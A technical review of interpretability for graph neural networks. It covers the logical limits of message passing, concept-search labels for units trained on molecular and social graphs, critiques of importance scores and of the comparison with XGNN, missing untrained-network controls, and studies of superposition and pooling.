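Researchers can only find out by experiment which concepts a unit in an image network can detect, but for message passing, logic provides much of the answer. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) connected these networks to graded modal logic, whose formulas describe a node by its type and its neighbours. The simplest formula is "is of type t". If φ and ψ are formulas, so are "NOT φ", "φ AND ψ" and "at least N neighbours satisfy φ". *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) defines the depth of a formula as the number of neighbour clauses nested inside one another. A formula of depth two depends on nodes up to two steps away, as does a node's state after two layers.

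Barceló and colleagues proved that for every such formula there is a message-passing network that computes it correctly at every node of every graph. In their construction, each unit holds the truth value of one part of the formula, 1 for true and 0 for false. The network adds up neighbours' states and applies a truncated ReLU, $\sigma$, which sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The rules for a unit's next value are:

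- for "NOT φ", $\sigma(1 - \varphi)$;
- for "φ AND ψ", $\sigma(\varphi + \psi - 1)$;
- for "at least N neighbours satisfy φ", $\sigma(\text{sum of } \varphi \text{ over the neighbours} - N + 1)$.

A unit for a node type keeps its starting value. One example formula, "is an oxygen, and has a neighbour with at least two oxygen neighbours", picks out the oxygens of the nitro group in nitrobenzene.

| Unit | What it stands for | Next value | Correct from layer | Atoms where it is 1 |
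|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is an oxygen | unit 1 | start | both oxygens |
| 2 | at least two neighbours satisfy 1 | σ(neighbours' sum of unit 1 − 1) | 1 | nitrogen |
| 3 | at least one neighbour satisfies 2 | σ(neighbours' sum of unit 2) | 2 | both oxygens, one carbon |
| 4 | 1 AND 3 | σ(unit 1 + unit 3 − 1) | 3 | both oxygens |

Every unit in this network is a perfect concept detector, so the strict ideal that Xuanyuan and colleagues call unrealistic is at least possible. But Barceló and colleagues set the weights by hand, and a trained network could spread the parts of a formula over combinations of units. The networks that Xuanyuan and colleagues studied also don't use a truncated ReLU. With an ordinary ReLU, unit 2 would have a value of 2 at an atom with three oxygen neighbours, so it would partly count oxygens instead of only marking whether the concept is present.

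Barceló and colleagues also proved a converse. If a property can be written in first-order logic, the standard logic of "some node" and "every node", but not in graded modal logic, no network of this kind can compute it, whatever functions it uses to combine the neighbours. Units can, however, compute some properties outside first-order logic. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a node with twice as many neighbours of one type as of another. A network can detect this by comparing two sums, whereas graded modal logic can only compare a count with a fixed number. According to *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025), the match with graded modal logic is exact for networks with bounded aggregation, which count identical neighbours only up to some limit. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical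 Characterizations* (2024) goes beyond first-order logic to find logics for further classes of networks, including those with a truncated ReLU. GIN's sum counts neighbours without limit, so a search built on yes-or-no concepts may be unable to produce an accurate formula for some of its units.

### Distance and rings

In a graph network with L layers, a node's state can depend only on nodes at most L steps away. Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of L + 2 red nodes. Turning the last node green doesn't change the first node's state, so no unit can detect "red, in a graph that contains a green node".

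They also trained networks on a task of this kind, in which the correct answer for a node was yes if it was red and its graph had at least one blue node. The answer was yes for only about 20% of nodes, so always answering no would be about 80% accurate. On chains, a standard seven-layer network reached 89% on its own training data, and a seven-layer GIN reached 86%. When each node also received the sum of all node states in the graph, a single layer reached 100%. On randomly connected graphs, where most nodes are only a few steps apart, the standard seven-layer network reached 97%. The networks of Xuanyuan and colleagues combine all nodes only after the last layer, so the limit applies to every unit they scored.

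Rings are harder to detect than distant nodes, because extra layers don't help. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes with two neighbours each. If all twelve nodes start in the same state, each node adds up the same two neighbour states in every layer, so all twelve still share one state after each layer. Pooling then combines six identical states for each graph, so the network gives both graphs the same output. *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (2022) points out that such networks cannot count the separate pieces of a graph when its nodes have no features.

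The proof of the converse uses a general version of this argument. Starting from a node, one can draw a tree of all the paths that lead away from it, including paths that turn back. In both the hexagon and the triangles, every node in the tree leads to two more, so the number of nodes doubles at each level. Two nodes with the same tree have the same state in any message-passing network, and the tree does not show whether a path has returned to its starting point.

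Node types, or colours, sometimes help the Weisfeiler–Lehman test separate graphs. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) constructs pairs of graphs made of rings, where both graphs have the same prime number of nodes. The test can separate these pairs unless all nodes have the same colour. With six nodes, colours may not be enough to separate two triangles from a hexagon. If each triangle has a red, a green and a blue node, and the hexagon repeats red, green, blue twice, every node in both graphs has one neighbour of each of the other two colours.

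The same thing happens in real molecules. Decalin consists of two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl consists of two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. If the graph shows only carbons and the bonds between them, the two molecules have identical node states at every layer, so no unit can respond differently to the six-carbon and five-carbon rings. *A Novel Higher-order Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Convolution* (2020) reports that detecting rings of up to seven nodes requires at least the two-dimensional form of the test, which compares pairs of nodes instead of single nodes.

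Xuanyuan and colleagues describe one of their MUTAG units as a carbon ring detector. Like any unit in a three-layer GIN, it cannot distinguish a bare ring of six carbons from the middle of a seven-carbon chain, so it may detect something like "a carbon whose carbon neighbours have further carbon neighbours". The name can still help predict what the unit does on similar molecules. But by the paper's definition, a person should be able to predict a concept's mask on any graph, and on a graph with a long chain, the unit would not follow the mask for "carbon ring". None of the base concepts involves rings, so the name must come partly from looking at pictures of the activations.

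### Fitted and fixed thresholds

In vision, the threshold depends only on the unit, both in Network Dissection, which uses a fixed 0.5%, and in the activation ranges of La Rosa and colleagues. Mu and Andreas counted every activation above zero as firing in their language network. All of these methods compare every concept with the same firing pattern. The graph search instead compares each concept at the threshold where it matches best, so two labels for the same unit may refer to different sets of nodes, as "nitrogen or oxygen" and "nitrogen or next to a nitrogen" do.

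A fitted threshold removes the ceiling that the 0.5% rule puts on scores for common concepts. In nitrobenzene, "nitrogen or oxygen" covers a third of the atoms, which would cap the score at 0.015 under that rule. With a fitted threshold, the nitrobenzene unit scores 0.91. Xuanyuan and colleagues conclude that concepts in graph networks are more interpretable than those in earlier work on vision and language, and attribute this to the networks having fewer layers, but some of the difference could come from the threshold.

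Fitting the threshold also makes it easier for an uninformative label to score well. Suppose a unit has the same positive activation at every atom of every molecule, so it can't distinguish one atom from another. At a threshold of 0, it fires everywhere. The label "not an iodine" then scores a perfect 1 on every molecule without iodine, and "carbon" scores 6/9 × 6/9 = 0.44 on nitrobenzene. These labels resemble the "black OR blue OR grey" formulas that La Rosa and colleagues found for weak activations in image networks. Repeating their comparison with an untrained network would be valuable for graphs too, since a score of 0.5 could be a fairly good match for a rare concept or little more than chance for a common one.

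### Chosen and broad vocabularies

Mu and Andreas searched more than a thousand concepts that people had labelled for other purposes. The graph search uses fewer than 30 concepts for molecules, so it has far fewer chances to find a match by accident. But it can only return labels that its vocabulary can express, and the graph researchers choose that vocabulary with the task in mind. If all the concepts for film-industry graphs are about numbers of neighbours, every label will be too.

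This is less circular than it seems, because if all nodes start out the same, a node's state after one round of the Weisfeiler–Lehman test corresponds to its number of neighbours, as *Graph Neural Networks with Precomputed Node Features* (2022) notes. A first-layer GIN unit can then respond only to that number. The second fraction in the score also helps to show whether a cut-off is real. A unit with activation ReLU(d − 7), where d is the number of neighbours, scores 1 for "more than 7 neighbours" but less for "more than 9", because some of its activation lies at nodes with 8 or 9. However, neither label describes how the activation keeps growing as neighbours are added.

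The vocabulary is more restrictive in deeper layers. A unit in a three-layer network can depend on nodes three steps away, but the base concepts reach at most two steps, and joining them with AND, OR and NOT doesn't extend their reach. The search also can't express some two-step properties. For example, "has a carbon neighbour that itself has three neighbours" is a formula of graded modal logic, but the closest combination of molecule concepts is "next to a carbon AND has a neighbour with three neighbours". In nitrobenzene, the carbon that holds the nitro group satisfies the second formula but not the first, because its carbon neighbours have only two neighbours each and the neighbour with three is the nitrogen.

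Xuanyuan and colleagues run the search on the training graphs, so the formula, the threshold and the score are fitted to the same data. Testing a label on other graphs would take much less work than in vision, because nobody has to outline concepts in images. Researchers could also build graphs that separate rival labels, just as chlorobenzene separates the two labels that tied on nitrobenzene.

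## What units in trained graph networks were found to detect

Before anyone scored units on graphs, Duvenaud, Maclaurin and colleagues (2015) looked at what activates units most in *Convolutional Networks on Graphs for Learning Molecular Fingerprints*. A molecular fingerprint is a list of numbers that records which small fragments a molecule contains. To make the standard kind, a program passes each atom and its surroundings through a fixed scrambling function called a hash, then writes a 1 at the resulting place in the list. Even a small change to the fragment moves the 1 to a different place.

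Duvenaud and colleagues replaced the hash with a trainable message-passing layer. Each atom divides a total of 1 among all the entries instead of choosing a single entry, and the network adds up these shares over the atoms. If two atoms each give 0.9 to entry 17, that entry gets at least 1.8. Similar fragments now activate the same entry, so an entry behaves like a unit with sum pooling.

They trained the network to predict solubility and examined the fragments that most activated its most predictive entries. The entry most predictive of solubility responded to fragments with an OH group, which attracts water, while the one most predictive of insolubility responded to repeated rings. They also trained on two toxicity data sets. The most predictive entry responded to a sulphur atom attached to an aromatic ring in one, and to fused aromatic rings, which are well-known carcinogens, in the other.

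These results make chemical sense, but they cover only a few entries chosen for their predictive power, and only the fragments that activated each entry most strongly. Nobody counted how often an entry also responded to something else. An earlier toxicity study had labelled units by searching a hand-made list of toxic fragments for the best match. Duvenaud and colleagues considered the list restrictive and did not use one. Xuanyuan and colleagues used a list again, but their search can combine its items into formulas.

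### Four data sets

Xuanyuan and colleagues trained networks on four standard data sets, each with two classes. Three of the networks use GIN layers. The one for Reddit-Binary, a set of discussion threads, uses GCN layers because training was more stable on its large graphs. The main units they describe follow.

| Data set | Unit | Where it fires | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 0 | carbon rings | favours "mutagenic" |
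| MUTAG | 11 | nitro groups | favours "mutagenic" |
| MUTAG | 22 | everything outside carbon rings and nitro groups | favours "non-mutagenic" |
| MUTAG | 28 | atoms other than fluorine and chlorine with exactly one carbon neighbour | not stated clearly |
| Reddit-Binary | 51 | a few users who each reply to many others | favours "question and answer" |
| Reddit-Binary | 20 | users with more than a certain number of neighbours | favours "question and answer" |
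| Reddit-Binary | 46 | users more than one step from a well-connected user | counts against "discussion" |
| IMDB-Binary (film industry) | 21 | nodes with at most 7 neighbours | favours "action" |
| IMDB-Binary | 12 | nodes with at most 5 neighbours | favours "romance" |
| IMDB-Binary | 7 | nodes with many neighbours | favours "romance" |
| PROTEINS | 42 | areas with many nodes of type A and few of type C | not stated |
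| PROTEINS | 12 | areas with many nodes of type C | not stated |

The MUTAG units are consistent with known chemistry, since nitro groups are a recognised cause of mutations, especially together with aromatic rings. But the dataset comes from a 1991 study of aromatic nitro compounds, so most molecules in both classes probably contain a ring and a nitro group. If so, the presence of either would do little to distinguish the classes, and the network would need to use their number or arrangement. Sum pooling makes counting easy because a unit that fires on ring atoms has a larger total for a molecule with more rings.

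This may also explain why the carbon-ring units contributed much more to the predictions than the others. In nitrobenzene, six atoms belong to the ring and three to the nitro group. With equal activations and weights, the ring unit would contribute twice as much as the nitro unit because it fires on more atoms.

In the discussion threads, the few-to-many pattern looks like a small group of experts answering many people's questions. Unit 46 is harder to interpret. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that the same users comment repeatedly in a discussion, and since each user is one node, a long exchange between them doesn't produce a long chain in the graph. A user at the end of a long chain would therefore be evidence against a discussion.

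The film-industry graphs gave the highest scores. Almost all active units depended on the number of neighbours, and many had a perfect score of 1. Units 21 and 12 have similar labels but favour opposite genres. Both fire at nodes with up to 5 neighbours, but only unit 21, which favours "action", fires at nodes with 6 or 7. If the labels are exact, those nodes make "action" more likely because unit 12 does not offset the effect of unit 21. Xuanyuan and colleagues conclude that the network uses small differences in the size of the communities around the best-connected people.

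In the PROTEINS data set, each node stands for a stretch of the protein chain, and its type is the shape of that stretch: helix, sheet or turn. Units 42 and 12 therefore respond to which shapes lie close together. Xuanyuan and colleagues incorrectly describe the three node types, labelled A, B and C, as types of amino acid. They don't state which letter stands for which shape, so readers can learn little about biology from the labels.

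Several units often detected almost the same thing. The MUTAG network had at least three units for nitro groups, with slightly different formulas and sometimes very different activation strengths. Xuanyuan and colleagues attribute this to training, which does nothing to make units differ from one another. They suggest that removing some of these units could shrink the network, but didn't try it.

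### Measuring a unit's importance

Because so many units were redundant, Xuanyuan and colleagues found ablation a poor measure of importance. They instead calculated how differently a unit affects the scores of the classes. If $n_G^k$ is the pooled value of unit $k$ for graph $G$, and $w_k^j$ is the weight from that value to the score of class $j$, then

$$\text{importance}(k) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{G \in D} \text{Var}\big(w_k^1 n_G^k, \ldots, w_k^r n_G^k\big),$$

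where $r$ is the number of classes and $D$ is the data set. With two classes, the variance for a single graph is

$$\frac{(w_k^1 - w_k^2)^2}{4}\,(n_G^k)^2.$$

In the four-atom chain from the first section, unit p has a pooled value of 1 and weights of 4 and −2, so its importance is 36/4 × 1 = 9. Unit q has a pooled value of 5 and weights of −0.5 and 0.5, so its importance is 1/4 × 25 = 6.25. A unit with equal weights for both classes has an importance of 0, as it should.

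However, the formula takes the variance across classes, not across graphs. A unit with a pooled value of 5 in every graph and weights of −0.5 and 0.5 would also get 6.25, even though it adds the same amounts to the class scores every time and a constant could replace it without changing any prediction. Units that fire on many nodes tend to have large pooled values, so their scores may be too high.

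A second measure asks whether a unit's activation goes with correct predictions:

$$\text{correctness}(k) = \big|\text{Corr}(n_G^k,\, -L_G)\big|.$$

$L_G$ is the network's loss on graph $G$, which is small when the network gives the right class a high probability. The bars take the absolute value of the correlation, which removes its sign. If a unit's pooled values on four graphs are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the unit is most active where the network does worst, but its correctness is still 1. High correctness therefore shows that a unit's activity is related to the network's performance, but not that the unit improves performance.

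To compare these measures with the units' scores, Xuanyuan and colleagues trained ten networks on each data set, using different splits of training and test graphs. They left out the film-industry graphs because almost every unit there scored highly. On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, the scores formed roughly a bell curve, with more units near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. The most important units also scored around 0.5, which the researchers take to suggest that important units are harder to describe with simple rules.

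The bell-shaped distribution of scores could produce this result by itself. Ten networks with 64 last-layer units each have 640 such units in total. If 400 of them score between 0.4 and 0.6, 40 score above 0.8, and importance is unrelated to score, the most important unit is ten times as likely to come from the middle group as from the top one. Xuanyuan and colleagues found no negative correlation between score and importance. Their data therefore show that the best-described units aren't the ones that matter most, but not that the important units are especially hard to describe.

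The score and correctness were positively related on MUTAG and slightly so on Reddit-Binary. This resembles Mu and Andreas's result for a scene network, although their measure distinguishes helping from hurting. Xuanyuan and colleagues consider a score of 0.5 good enough for a useful explanation. They judged this by looking at the results rather than by testing whether people can predict what such units do.

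### Lower scores with more training and more layers

They trained networks for between 1 and 400 epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged the scores of the last-layer units. The average generally fell with longer training. Two MUTAG networks, one trained for 100 epochs and the other for 400, had the same test accuracy but clearly different average scores. On Reddit-Binary, accuracy improved during the first 50 epochs while the scores stayed almost the same. After that, the scores dropped sharply and accuracy barely improved.

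Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and recommend considering both when deciding how long to train. They did not follow this advice for the networks in their examples. They trained the main MUTAG network for 850 epochs, more than twice as long as any network in this experiment. If the trend continues beyond 400 epochs, the nitro and ring units come from a network whose average score is well below its peak.

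The average may fall because training turns simple units into ones that combine several properties, which makes them more useful but harder to describe with fewer than 30 base concepts. It may also fall because some units stop firing and so can't match any concept. The average alone can't distinguish these cases or show whether the drop affects units that the network relies on.

In networks with ten message-passing layers, the average score was also lower in later layers, and the last layer usually scored below the last layer of the shallower networks. The ten-layer networks were less accurate too. Xuanyuan and colleagues see a possible link to "oversqueezing", the difficulty deep graph networks have in passing on information from many nodes.

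The vocabulary may be part of the problem. Since the base concepts reach at most two steps, even a unit that perfectly detects some property five steps away would get a low score. To separate this effect from a real loss of clarity, researchers would have to test deeper layers against concepts that reach further.

### Explaining a class

The study also uses the labelled units to explain what a network detects in a class. For each class, it lists the last-layer units with a positive weight to that class, along with each unit's best formula and a picture of its activation on one training graph. That graph is the one containing the node where the unit's activation is highest.

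In this picture, which Xuanyuan and colleagues call a graph concept activation map, each node's value is its activation multiplied by the unit's effect on the class score. In these networks, that effect is the weight. Each edge's value is the sum of the values at its two ends. For unit p and the class "toxic", the four atoms of the chain have values 0, 4, 0 and 0, and the three bonds have values 4, 4 and 0. Under sum pooling, the node values add up to the unit's total contribution, 4.

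Two methods rank the units for an individual graph. The first uses the size of this contribution. The second scales each unit's output by a number between 0 and 1 and searches for the numbers that make the chosen class most likely. Units with high final numbers are considered important. Unlike ablation, this search adjusts all the units together.

Selecting units by positive weight can mislead, since only the difference between a unit's weights for the two classes affects the prediction. A unit with a weight of 4 for romance and 5 for action would appear in the explanation for romance even though it shifts the prediction towards action. This problem could arise in the film-industry network, which has units with positive weights for both genres. Selecting units by the difference between the weights would avoid it.

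### The comparison with XGNN

Xuanyuan and colleagues compare their explanations with those of XGNN, which Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, presented as the first method for explaining a whole graph network instead of single predictions. It is the graph equivalent of synthesising an image, but for a class rather than a unit. An image can change by tiny amounts, so an algorithm can follow the gradient. An edge either exists or doesn't, so XGNN trains a second network to build a graph edge by edge:

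1. Start from one node, such as a carbon atom.
2. Add an edge, either between two existing nodes or to a new node.
3. Give the classifier the new graph and compute a reward. With two classes, this is the probability of the chosen class minus 0.5, plus the average of the same quantity over ten trial completions of the graph. Breaking a rule, such as giving an atom too many bonds, lowers the reward.
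4. Undo the step if the reward is negative. Use the reward to improve the building network, and repeat.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on a classifier that separates graphs with cycles from graphs without. The graphs they generated for the "cyclic" class always contained a cycle, and they concluded that the classifier very likely detects circular structures. But their cyclic training graphs were rings, wheels, grids and circular ladders, in which every node normally has at least two neighbours. The others were stars, trees and paths, which always have nodes with only one neighbour. The classifier also received each node's number of neighbours as input, so it could have solved the task by detecting nodes with one neighbour, without detecting cycles. Testing it on a ring with a tail attached, which has both a cycle and a node with one neighbour, would help distinguish the two explanations.

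On MUTAG, XGNN generated graphs with carbon rings and nitro groups for the "mutagenic" class, and often with chlorine for the "non-mutagenic" class. But when it started from a chlorine atom, it still generated a graph that the classifier labeled mutagenic.

When Xuanyuan and colleagues ran XGNN on their own networks, the results were much worse. The graphs it generated for "mutagenic" contained no carbon rings, and those for the discussion threads showed no few-to-many pattern. For "romance", XGNN found no graph with a probability above 0.8, even after careful tuning. For "action", it never generated more than a single node. Xuanyuan and colleagues also point out that readers have to interpret a generated graph themselves, without the score that comes with a formula.

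The formulas do have that advantage, but the comparison is weak. Xuanyuan and colleagues judged the two methods' outputs by eye. They didn't ask people to predict the network's behaviour from either explanation, as Borowski and colleagues had done for image units. The missing carbon rings may also be due more to the networks than to XGNN, because Yuan and colleagues had used XGNN to obtain rings from a MUTAG classifier with GCN layers and mean pooling. A search that stops at a single node has failed to run properly, so it is little evidence of how useful a successful XGNN explanation would be.

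### High scores without training

A bigger doubt is whether the scores reflect anything the network learned. Message passing sums over neighbours before applying any trained weight, so a unit could match a concept about neighbours even in an untrained network. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no one has reported it as a result for these networks.

Take a graph in which every node starts with the value 1. Xuanyuan and colleagues don't state the starting values for the film-industry graphs, but a constant is a common choice when nodes have no types. After one GIN-style sum, a node with $d$ neighbours has the value $1 + d$. Suppose a unit's random starting weights happen to multiply this sum by −0.5 and add 4.5. Its activation is then

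$$\text{ReLU}\big(4.5 - 0.5\,(1 + d)\big),$$

which is above zero exactly when the node has at most 7 neighbours. In every graph that contains such nodes, the unit scores a perfect 1 for "at most 7 neighbours", the same label as unit 21. Other random weights produce other cut-offs. If the nodes start with their number of neighbours instead, as in the cycle classifier, the information is there before the first layer.

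Some perfect scores could be even less informative, since a unit that fires on every node scores 1 for any label that covers every node. The study reports that many units scored 1, but not how many of them had labels that cover nearly all nodes.

A similar problem applies to the nitro units. Xu and colleagues point out that when each node starts with a list that marks its type, adding up the lists of a node's neighbours already preserves the exact number of neighbours of each type. In nitrobenzene, a single untrained unit could have a weight of −1 for carbon and +1 for nitrogen and oxygen, with no added constant.

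| Atom | Own type plus neighbours' types | Weighted sum | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| nitrogen | 1 carbon, 1 nitrogen, 2 oxygens | 2 | 2 |
| each oxygen | 1 nitrogen, 1 oxygen | 2 | 2 |
| carbon attached to the nitro group | 3 carbons, 1 nitrogen | −2 | 0 |
| each other carbon | 3 carbons | −3 | 0 |

The unit fires on exactly the three atoms of the nitro group, so "nitrogen or oxygen" scores 1. Other weights can give the same result. If the three weights are drawn at random between −1 and 1, about 15% of units fire on exactly these atoms, or about ten in a layer of 64. So finding three nitro units in a trained network is not surprising in itself. The real network has three layers and processes more varied molecules, so the number there could be quite different, but one can't assume it would be zero.

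Experiments with random weights also suggest that untrained graph networks carry a lot of structural information. Duvenaud and colleagues compared standard molecular fingerprints with those from a network with large random weights. Distances between pairs of molecules under the two kinds of fingerprint correlated at 0.823, and both predicted solubility about equally well. Small random weights predicted it substantially better than either. A decade later, *On the Effectiveness of Random Weights in Graph Neural Networks* (Bui, 2025) proposed random weights as a lightweight and efficient alternative to trained ones. Both works concern whole networks, so they don't show how well single untrained units match concepts.

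The changes in scores during training also fit poorly with the claim that these graph networks learn to detect the concepts in their labels. Average scores were highest early on, when the weights were still close to their random starting values. If training were creating the detectors, one would expect the scores to rise. In the scene-trained AlexNet, object detectors began to appear only after about 10,000 iterations. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the vision study counted units above a cut-off while the graph study averaged scores. An early peak also isn't unique to graph networks, since class selectivity in the early and middle layers of a ResNet-50 peaked early in training too.

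Xuanyuan and colleagues attribute the high scores to the small number of layers. This is compatible with the untrained-weights explanation, since simple properties of the neighbourhood are still easy to read after a few rounds of addition. Scores drop in the ten-layer networks, which fits both explanations. Fitting the thresholds and choosing a vocabulary for each task probably raise the scores further, for both trained and untrained units.

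### The missing controls

The study does not report two experiments that could settle much of this. One is to run the same search on a network with its random starting weights. If units in the untrained film-industry network also score near 1, those scores reflect message passing and the choice of concepts. If the nitro units score 0.3 before training and 0.8 after, training clearly contributed to their scores. The comparison would take little work because the search and the concept masks already exist.

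The other is the rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet. It is particularly easy here, because sum pooling followed by one layer of weights leaves nothing in between that a rotation could disturb. If $h_v$ is the list of last-layer activations at node $v$, $W$ the output weights and $Q$ a random rotation, then

$$W \sum_v h_v = (WQ^\top) \sum_v Q h_v.$$

The rotated network makes the same predictions with 64 different directions in place of the original units. If these directions match the concepts as well as the units do, there is no reason to single out the units. Rotated values can be negative, so before making this comparison, researchers would have to adapt the part of the score that measures the share of total activation.

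Even good results on the controls would not rule out that training mainly sets the output weights. A network could keep its randomly initialised nitro and degree units and learn only which class each one should favour. Its class-level explanations would accurately describe how it uses these units, but the units would not be learned detectors. Comparing each unit's formula before and after training would show how often this happens.

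Labels that pass both controls could still fail on new graphs. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) starts from a reference graph and searches for another that produces matching activations. In several classic graph network designs, the search found graphs whose structure and node features were very different from the reference. A unit with matching activations on both graphs cannot reliably detect a concept that only one of them contains, so researchers could use such pairs to test labels.

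Published replications of these scores, or direct replies to them, are hard to find, though newer work such as *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) still cites the study. Xuanyuan has since moved from studying units to studying directions. A 2025 paper by Pertl and colleagues, on which he is joint first author, opens with the remark that a graph network's internal channels "rarely align with human concepts".

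## Directions, clusters and circuits in graph networks

The formula search gives each label to a single unit. If a network stores "in a nitro group" as a combination of ten units, the search may return ten mediocre matches even though the network represents the concept well. Pertl and colleagues looked for directions instead. They trained small graph networks on artificial tasks with known concepts, found a direction for each concept, and measured how much the directions overlap.

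### Two artificial tasks

In the chain task, every graph is a line of 20 nodes. Each node has no type with probability 0.1 and otherwise has one of 16 types. The network has to detect every type that occurs on two neighbouring nodes. Each of the 19 edges joins two nodes of the same type with probability 0.9²/16, so a chain has about one such edge on average.

The graphs in the ring task contain rings of three to six nodes joined by short paths, and each node's only input is its number of neighbours. One label is yes if the graph has both a triangle and a hexagon, and the other is yes if it has both a square and a pentagon. The network needs to detect all four ring lengths to predict both labels, although the training labels cover only the two pairs.

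Message passing cannot always distinguish a ring from a chain. In this task, each ring joins the rest of the graph at a single node, which has more neighbours than the ring's other nodes. A triangle therefore looks much like a chain of two ordinary nodes between two well-connected ones. The network can solve the task by detecting such chains, so "inside a triangle" is a convenient but probably inexact name for what it detects.

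Pertl and colleagues found the directions in two ways. For a concept such as "inside a triangle", they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of a node's last-layer activations. The weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept's direction. For each class in the chain task, they averaged the pooled vectors of all graphs labeled only with that class.

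### Features per axis

To measure sharing, they stack the directions as rows of a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_i$, which describe how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular axes. With $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

$$\text{EffRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

which estimates how many axes the features use. The number of features divided by the effective rank gives the features per axis.

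Suppose a layer has 16 units, with the directions for triangles and squares both along unit 1 and those for pentagons and hexagons both along unit 2. The two non-zero singular values are both $\sqrt{2}$, so each $p_i$ is 1/2 and the effective rank is $e^{\ln 2} = 2$. Dividing the four features by this rank gives 4/2 = 2 features per axis. This ratio would be 1 if the four directions were perpendicular and 4 if they were identical. If three features lay along unit 1 and one along unit 2, the singular values would be 1.73 and 1, the effective rank 1.93, and the features per axis 2.07.

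A second measure uses $c$, the average squared cosine over all pairs of directions:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\text{random}} - c_{\min}}.$$

Here $c_{\min}$ is the lowest average that that number of directions can reach in the dimensions they use, and $c_{\text{random}}$ is the average for random directions. A score of 0 is supposed to mean the best possible packing, and 1 means packing no better than random.

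The overlap can be 0 even when two features have the same direction. In the example with two features on each of two units, two of the six pairs have a squared cosine of 1 and the other four have 0, so $c = 1/3$. This is the minimum for four directions in two dimensions, so the overlap is 0, even though triangles and squares have exactly the same direction. Four directions spaced evenly at 45-degree intervals would also score 0, so the cosines themselves are easier to interpret.

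### Wider layers

On the chain task, Pertl and colleagues tested GCN, GIN and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They varied the width of the last layer and trained 16 networks of each kind at each width. Both measures fell as the layer widened, rose at around 16 units, where there was one unit per class, and then fell again.

They explain the three phases by two effects of extra width. A wider layer gives existing features room to spread out and lets the network learn features it had no room for. Spreading out dominates at first, new features at around 16 units, and spreading out again once the network has learned what it can. This seems plausible, because the rise came when the number of learned features was levelling off. It also means that existing features need not become harder to separate in the middle phase. Features per axis has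 the number of learned features as its numerator, so it can rise simply because the network has learned more.

In wide layers, the class averages of the pooled vectors came close to one feature per axis, but the directions for concepts at individual nodes often stayed about as entangled as random directions, or more so. The final weights can apparently separate classes even when the node states mix the concepts that make up those classes. This matters for labelling units because Xuanyuan and colleagues compared units with concepts at the nodes, where the entanglement remains.

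### Ring lengths that share a direction

A shortage of units doesn't explain the shared directions in the ring task, because each layer had 16 units for four ring lengths. Here is how often the directions for different lengths had an absolute cosine above 0.9, over 250 training runs for each kind of network.

| Network | Pooling | Nodes: at least one pair | Nodes: every pair | Pooled vectors: at least one pair |
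|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | mean | 87.8% | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| GCN | maximum | 78.8% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| GAT | mean | 64.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GAT | maximum | 63.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |
| GIN | mean | 44.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| GIN | maximum | 41.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |

Two random directions in 16 dimensions are almost never this close. The pairs were usually triangles with squares, or pentagons with hexagons. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to message passing, which builds every ring detector from sums over short walks through the graph. Rings of similar length share many of these walks. After pooling, the directions match the task more closely. In GIN with mean pooling, for example, triangles align with hexagons, the pair that one of the labels requires.

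Many of the networks with many features per axis were also very accurate, so failed training alone does not explain the sharing. Some of it could still come from weak probes. A probe counted as successful if it ranked a node with the concept above one without it 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Probes for triangles and squares might both pass by detecting a vague property such as "in a small ring".

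Pertl and colleagues conclude that maximum pooling reduces sharing. The nine-point drop for GCN is probably real, but the drops of one and three points for GAT and GIN could easily be due to chance. Sharing increased in the pooled vectors of GAT and GIN.

### Why sharper pooling favours single units

They have better evidence that the choice of pooling affects whether features line up with units. For directions $c_1, \ldots, c_k$, their alignment index is

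$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \frac{\max_j |c_{\ell j}|}{\|c_\ell\|},$$

which is 1 if each direction lies along a single unit. They give $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the value for random directions in a layer of $d$ units, but this is the minimum, which requires equal weight on every unit. With 16 units, the minimum is 0.25 and random directions score about 0.5. An index of 0.5 would therefore show no preference for single units at all.

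To move gradually from mean to maximum pooling, they used a power mean. For activations of zero or more at $N$ nodes, it is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v} x_v^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

If a unit's activations are 4, 0, 0 and 0, their power mean is 1 for $p = 1$ (the ordinary mean), 2 for $p = 2$, and close to 4 for very large $p$. Alignment increased when $p$ rose above 1, although in narrow layers it sometimes fell when $p$ exceeded 2. Using the power mean inside the last message-passing layer also aligned the node features with units and reduced the number of features per axis.

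Average and sum pooling treat all directions alike, so rotating the node states only rotates the pooled vector. Max pooling works on each unit separately, so its result depends on how features line up with the units. Suppose a feature has length 1 in a 16-unit layer, and irrelevant nodes have noise of up to 0.3 in every unit. If the network spreads the feature evenly, its value in each unit is 0.25, and the maximum may select noise in all 16. If the feature lies on a single unit, its value of 1 exceeds the noise and the maximum keeps it.

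Training reinforces this effect because the gradient that reaches a node is proportional to $x_v^{p-1}$. With $p = 3$, an activation of 2 gets four times the gradient of an activation of 1. Large values therefore grow faster, which concentrates a feature on the units where it is already strong.

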